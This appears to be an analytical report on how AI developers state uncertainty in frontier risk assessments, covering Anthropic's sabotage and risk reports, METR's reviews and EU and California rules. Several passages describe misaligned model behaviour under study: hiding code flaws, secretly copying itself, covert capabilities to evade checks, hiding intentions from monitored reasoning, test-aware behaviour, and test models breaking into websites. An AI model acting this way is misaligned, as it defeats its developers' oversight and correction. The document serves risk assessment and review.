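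Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and the company's testers set lower alert thresholds as early warnings. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Readers can therefore see roughly how close the model is to the critical level, which they couldn't learn from "not reached" alone. The thresholds don't show how likely it is that the tests underestimated the model.

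OpenAI used the precautionary form again in August 2026, saying it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Less than a month later, on 1 September, it replaced this provisional statement with a firm one, designating Astra as its first model at that level. A developer that leaves "cannot rule out" in place for a year should explain what evidence it is waiting for.

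The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats this as a problem for governments too, calling it an "evidence dilemma". Officials who wait for strong evidence may act too late, while those who act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless. Because its writers don't have to decide whether to release a product, the report can describe gaps in the evidence and disagreements among experts without settling on one rating. It gives no overall probability of catastrophe, and of all these documents it comes closest to a statement of deep uncertainty. This makes it more useful to ministers who want to know what is in dispute than to executives who must choose a release date.

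### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic began rating its overall risk in words with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In the full version, Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that might help people misuse AI or reveal commercial secrets, so the public saw the conclusion without all the reasons for it.

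Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and described the risk in nearly the same words, as "very low but not negligible". The company had decided to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold that required one, to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". This was a sensible response to model uncertainty, because Anthropic could write the report without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

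The wider February report covers four threats.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and so speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

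For sabotage, Anthropic describes eight routes to disaster, such as a model hiding flaws in computer code for a later model to exploit. It considers them "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance about the whole. It rates the defences against each route as strong, moderate or weak. For the route in which a model secretly sets up a copy of itself inside the company, the model's probable lack of any wish to do so counts as a moderate defence and monitoring as a weak one. Anthropic gives no rule for getting from these ratings to "very low". As EFSA's scientists pointed out, "negligible" is a judgement about what people should accept, so "not negligible" means only that the risk deserves attention.

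The rating for automated research has no qualifier, although the evidence behind it was weakening. On Anthropic's set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would show that a model fell short of an entry-level researcher, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed. The rating is still defensible, because the threat is that AI replaces whole research teams, which is far harder than matching a beginner. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was finding the rating harder to support with concrete tests, but it should have stated that doubt beside the rating.

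Anthropic's "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons covers at least three problems. Anthropic had not worked out in detail what kinds of help from AI would matter most to a weapons programme. It also could not tell how much danger a test score implied. On questions about creative biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 and people with doctorates scored 0.14, but Anthropic called this a weak signal with no clear threshold. Finally, its experts disagreed about a trial in which scientists used the model to plan new biological work. Some plans worried some of the experts, but no plan worried all of them. More runs of the existing tests would not help with any of these problems, which would instead require a better threat model, a study linking scores to real ability, and a report of each expert's view.

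Anthropic did better on known weapons, where it stated an assumption and what would follow if it were wrong. It expects that an unskilled attacker would need weeks or months of guidance from a model, so its safeguards concentrate on "universal jailbreaks", tricks that repeatedly get round a model's defences. Anthropic wrote that if a single conversation were enough, the safeguards would still reduce the risk, but it would have less confidence in them. It also repeated an earlier estimate that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10.

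### A rise that the scale could hardly show

In April 2026, Anthropic reassessed the risk for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison with previous models was necessary because the scale is so coarse. Anthropic never said what range "very low" covers, but if it covered everything below one in 1,000, the risk could grow fiftyfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, without a change of label.

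Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim about its safeguards. It had originally said that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the corrected version, it claimed an achievable path only for "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified", which leaves out problems that nobody has found. Anthropic recorded the change in a dated list, and few developers correct a single sentence so openly.

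The August report raised the rating for misalignment (here, a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and concludes that the change reflected uncertainty, not new evidence.

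Greater uncertainty alone can justify raising a risk rating. For example, an argument might put a risk at one in 10,000 if it is sound, while the risk is one in 100 if it isn't. If the chance of a flaw rises from 1% to 5%, the total risk triples from about 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, with no change to the argument. But the incidents at Anthropic were also direct evidence about its claim that it would notice a misbehaving model. Anthropic had unintentionally given models internet access in 141,006 test runs, the models broke into real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records. Changing a label from "very low" to "low" doesn't show whether the central estimate rose, the range widened, or both.

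### Breaking the risk into claims

The most detailed public reading of the August report comes from the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to stop. For each kind of misalignment, it calculates

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that gets past the safeguards

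It then adds the results for three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, any unknown misalignment present across a wide range of situations (which Anthropic calls pervasive), and any unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Will safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already seen; expected harm low | Likely |
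| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm low, with less confidence | Likely |

This improves on a single label because a critic can see which entry supports the conclusion and challenge it directly. The equation itself is also sound, because its categories cover every case. But nobody can multiply the entries without first deciding which numbers the words stand for. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% to the climate panel and 5–20% to US intelligence analysts. If "somewhat likely" to be stopped means 50–80%, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and gets through is 1–10% on the intelligence scale and 0–5% on the climate scale. The harm it would then do has no rating.

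Words also hide dependence between the entries. Anthropic's argument rests on a claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to evade its checks. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without this one. Suppose it is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and the safeguards miss 20% of the harm. If it is false, the figures are 20% and 90%. (All these numbers are invented.) An assessor who averages each column first gets 2.9% × 27%, or about 0.8%. The correct calculation is

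0.9 × 1% × 20% + 0.1 × 20% × 90% ≈ 2%

The first method understates the result by more than half, and about 90% of the correct figure comes from the case where the central claim is false. thezvi argues similarly, without numbers, that if pervasive misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so the safeguards probably haven't stopped it.

Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, for example through planted bad training data, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall risk could not have been "very low", whatever the rest of the argument showed. Anthropic may have used the word more loosely in that claim, but readers can't check. The Next Web reports that an instance of Claude with access to internal documents found that the decision to raise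 the overall rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". A range of the participants' own estimates would have shown that disagreement, but the single word "low" does not.

### Numbers for novel weapons

In February, Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would require three unlikely events. A well-resourced group would have to try to make the weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Anthropic called the whole sequence "highly unlikely" but gave no figures. By August, according to thezvi, it had put the chance of an attempt at 1–10% for each possible attacker, the chance of success at 1–10%, and the chance of use at 5–20% per decade. Overall estimates ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade.

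For a single attacker, the probabilities of the three steps multiply to between one in 200,000 and one in 500. The overall figures are ten times higher at both ends, which suggests that they are based on about ten possible attackers. That assumption matters as much as any of the three steps, because 30 attackers would triple the result.

The top of the range is also 400 times the bottom. If there are ten attackers and each step's probability is equally plausible at every point of its range on a logarithmic scale, the average is about one in 600 when the steps vary independently and one in 300 when they rise and fall together. A reader who knows only the two ends of the range can't tell which average is closer to Anthropic's view.

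Even so, the numbers improved the debate. The blogger could say that the 5–20% estimate for use was far too low, and ask whether the chance of success might depend on how much AI helps. He could say only that the conclusion about misalignment was "kind of vibey", because no one has defined "low" for that rating.

The threshold for novel weapons also changed between the two reports. In February, Anthropic said its models lacked the ability to "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The Next Web reports that the August threshold applies only to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might now give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Both verdicts were "not met", so comparing them alone would hide a large change in the evidence.

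### The gap that nobody had listed

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these had been off for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so a search of the logs for trouble would have found nothing.

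The February report appeared while this gap was open. Its one clear number, one day in every 5 to 10, concerned people who found a way round the classifiers, but the contractors had no classifiers to get round. Anthropic was running regular tests to check that the filters worked equally well on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's, but these tests didn't include the contractor platforms. The number may have been quite accurate for the threat it described, but no error bar around it would have covered the contractor route, which nobody had thought to list.

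After the discovery, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations. All but 62 came from the company's own staff or from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real risk, but wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

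Finding and closing a gap can give a developer reason to expect more remaining gaps than it did before. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its systems have an average of one unnoticed gap or an average of five, so it expects three. A year of checking has a 20% chance of finding each gap. The developer would find at least one gap 18% of the time in the first case and 63% of the time in the second, so a discovery makes the second case 78% likely. After closing whatever it found, the developer should expect about 3.3 gaps to remain, compared with the three it expected before checking.

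Anthropic's sentence is one of the clearest statements of completeness uncertainty that any developer has published. In it, the company gives the reason for its doubt and the direction in which the estimate should move, though not how far. Anthropic also showed how an earlier judgement had held up, which readers seldom get to see. It changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" after acknowledging that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

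### Figures for the pace of research

Anthropic was more willing to give numbers for the speed of AI research. Its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Later estimates of the speedup factor were at least 1.5, then 1.7, and 1.9 from METR.

Only METR's statement, with an interval that reaches 2.8, shows that the evidence is consistent with a value above 2. The interval doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR measured how much faster Anthropic's models had improved, whatever the cause, and the threshold counts only the speedup due to AI. But reporting 1.7 or 1.9 without an interval would make the company look more safely below the threshold than the data justify.

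### Why developers avoid numbers

The most common reason for not giving a single probability is disagreement. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This is a good reason not to publish one number, but the company could publish the lowest and highest estimates that its experts defend.

Another reason is that test results don't translate into probabilities of harm. That was Anthropic's position on novel weapons in February. The August figures show that a company in that position can still give wide ranges, but a range from one in 20,000 to one in 50 may be too wide to settle any decision.

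Some numbers would not make a risk assessment more informative. In its sabotage report, Anthropic wanted to show that its training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power, but it knew of no precise definition of "narrow". It asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each task from 0 to 100 for this danger, and none scored above 18, apart from a few cases where the grading failed. Nobody knows how a score of 18 relates to the level of risk, and the scores came from a model closely related to the one under assessment. Anthropic was right to present them as a check on its researchers' intuition and not as probabilities.

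The table lists the main statements by date. "None" in the last column means the developer gave neither a probability nor a confidence level with the phrase.

| Developer or author | Date | Phrase or figure | Main kind of uncertainty | Number or confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | "ineffective at autonomously replicating" | Epistemic: limited tests of an earlier version | None |
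| OpenAI | January 2024 | "at most a mild uplift" | Chance variation in a small sample | Average differences and significance tests |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" | Epistemic: which side of a threshold | None |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" | Epistemic: which side of a threshold | None |
| Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic | October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Not specified in the phrase | None |
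| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Epistemic: distance from a threshold | None |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | "evidence dilemma" | Deep uncertainty | None |
| Anthropic, on sabotage | February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" | Not specified in the phrase | None |
| Anthropic, on novel weapons | February 2026 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Model uncertainty and expert disagreement | None |
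| Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Not specified in the phrase | Direction of change only |
| OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Could not rule out the "Critical" level | Epistemic: which side of a threshold | None |
| Anthropic, on misalignment | August 2026 | "Low", up from "very low" | Model uncertainty | Relative confidence for some claims |
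| Anthropic, on novel weapons | August 2026 | One in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade | Epistemic, in three steps | Probability range |
| Anthropic, on the safeguard gap | August 2026 | "other, similar issues unknown to us" | Completeness | Direction of change only |
| METR, on Anthropic's progress | November 2026 | 1.9 times as fast | Statistical | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |

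## Checking another party's uncertainty statement

METR's interval for the pace of Anthropic's research gave readers information that the company's own figures did not. How much an outsider can add depends partly on what the developer has to disclose.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may choose the format, such as a probability distribution or a single word like "moderate". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

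The Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. In their report on each model, they must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use it, and say under what conditions their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, so two companies with the same evidence could choose very different ones.

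California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify how to express uncertainty, so "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" would be acceptable. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

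It is easier to show that a report is missing than to show that a published report states uncertainty badly. For example, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the watchdog group The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by not publishing a transparency report with its model Grok 4.5.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois (SB 315). SB 53 doesn't specify how to express uncertainty, so a state that copies it will have the same gap unless it adds its own rule.

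Outside review has mostly come about by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed September's voluntary White House accord.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For each main claim, it judges separately whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. In its first three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating but found significant problems in the argument for that rating.

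METR read an unredacted version of the October 2025 pilot report, along with Anthropic's internal review and sample test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. One assumption concerned training that might teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which Anthropic reads to detect deception. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published.

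METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. The evidence concerned complex tasks, but a model might learn to recognise a test, or to avoid mentioning a bad goal, without complex reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers, but published without waiting to settle every dispute.

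METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five redacted passages, considered the redactions justified, and said the hidden text had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about the supporting claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of those tests as artificial. Anthropic's revisions to the report removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

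Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had flaws and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold of doubling the pace of research, contrary to Anthropic's claim. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that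 was occurring".

METR estimates an overall speed-up factor of 1.9 for October, an increase of 0.9. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If AI supplies 80% of that increase, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 at the top, so the range includes the threshold of 2 even before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

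METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, answers to questions, one interview | Check for confidential information |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a veto |
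| Automated research in the February report, May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some monitoring results | Redaction and a veto |
| Misalignment in the August report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Redaction and a veto |
| Automated research in the August report, November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction |

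In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight". A reader who knows only that METR reviewed a report therefore can't tell how thorough the review was.

### Six questions for a reviewer

Reviewers with little time or access can still test an uncertainty statement by asking these questions in order.

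| Question | A satisfactory answer |
|---|---|
| Can the claim be wrong in a stated way? | It gives an event or number, a period and a model, so somebody could later show that it was false. |
| Which kind of uncertainty does it name? | It distinguishes chance, missing evidence, a doubtful argument, missing scenarios and disagreement. |
| Which input matters most? | It identifies the input that could change the conclusion most. |
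| Is the evidence for that input independent? | It says which people, data or assumptions the pieces of evidence share. |
| What is hidden? | It gives the type of information, the reason for withholding it, and whether the conclusion depends on it. |
| Would the decision survive the stated range? | The decision is the same at both ends, or the statement says where it changes. |

A good test case is the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was "very low". In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section containing this claim, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The details below come from the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

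"Very low" fails the first question because it gives no number or time period. But the report supported it with a narrower, testable claim that nobody could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. A reviewer should focus on that claim and on whether it justifies "very low".

That step contains an uncertainty the report did not name. METR objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early sign of what AI could do in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Both are model uncertainties, and more tests of whether Opus 4.6 can replace a researcher would not reduce either.

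The most influential input was the survey of 16 staff. Its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

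The 16 answers were not independent of one another or of the company. All the respondents worked for Anthropic, and the survey was described to them as a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Even so, five people at first gave a riskier answer, with three saying a replacement was likely and two saying it was already possible. If the 16 had been a random sample, the exact 95% interval for the share of staff who would at first give a riskier answer would run from 11% to 59%.

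Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, along with a sentence that omitted the survey's condition that any improvements to the model's tools be "modest".

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people strongly. But contacting only people who gave worrying answers biases a survey even without pressure. Suppose 20 of 100 employees believe a model has crossed a threshold, and one person in ten ticks the wrong box. At first, 26 people report a crossing, of whom 18 believe it and eight ticked the box by mistake. If the company talks only to those 26, it corrects the eight mistakes but misses the two believers who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so it reports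 18 instead of 20.

The report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including the survey questions and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had no specific redactions to assess, so a search for blacked-out text would not have shown what was hidden. METR learned of the 50% limit on the lowest answer through private correspondence. Reviewers should therefore ask for the wording of any survey that a report only summarises.

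The last question is whether the decision would be the same across the whole range. Anthropic had said that it would need to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that the model couldn't automate research. From the key survey question alone, the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher might have been anywhere from 0% to 50%, and 50% would surely count as less confident. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of outside evidence from its own tests and from months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science.

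A reviewer could therefore accept the rating for Opus 4.6 but reject the argument for it. The distinction matters for the next model because the company will decide whether to release it without months of public use as evidence. METR's review explicitly excluded the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

### Reasons to shade the truth

A developer has a reason to understate its doubts if it wants to release a model, and to overstate them if it fears blame. Overstating is the safer way to avoid blame because a statement like "we cannot rule it out" is hard to prove wrong. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may give developers more reason to overstate their doubts, since a vague warning is safer in court than a precise estimate.

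A scoring rule can penalise both habits. Suppose a developer gives a 90% interval for a new model's score on a test before anyone runs it. Statisticians can score the forecast with

penalty = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

If the model scores 52, a forecast of 40 to 45 gets a penalty of 145, which is its width of 5 plus 20 for each of the 7 points by which it missed. A forecast of 0 to 100 gets a penalty of 100, and a forecast of 35 to 60 gets 25. In its pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. A record of such predictions would show whether the team's ranges tend to be too narrow or too wide, though not whether the risk of a catastrophe is really "very low".

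Reviewers have incentives of their own. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but KSL reports that AI companies give METR free access to their models, which METR also relies on for its research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation.

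A favourable review is less informative when the reviewer depends on the party under review, even if the reviewer is honest about every detail. To take invented figures, suppose half of all risk reports are sound, and an independent reviewer endorses 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to 75%. If a reviewer who worries about losing access endorses 95% of sound reports and 70% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises the chance only to 58%. METR's lists of specific objections are harder to dismiss than its overall agreement, because readers can judge each objection for themselves.

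The right to veto a review creates a similar problem, since readers might see only the favourable ones. METR reduced this problem by getting permission to announce that its March and May reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture.

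The November reports came from an earlier arrangement with broader redaction rights. They show that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic on an important point, which is some evidence against the critics. But in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does at least list which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

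Anthropic says evaluators should not be "financially or operationally" dependent on the company they evaluate, but the company decides who gets access and could withdraw it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. thezvi noted in August that it had not done so for that month's report. A reviewer with guaranteed access, appointed by the trustees or a regulator, would have less to lose by disagreeing with the company.
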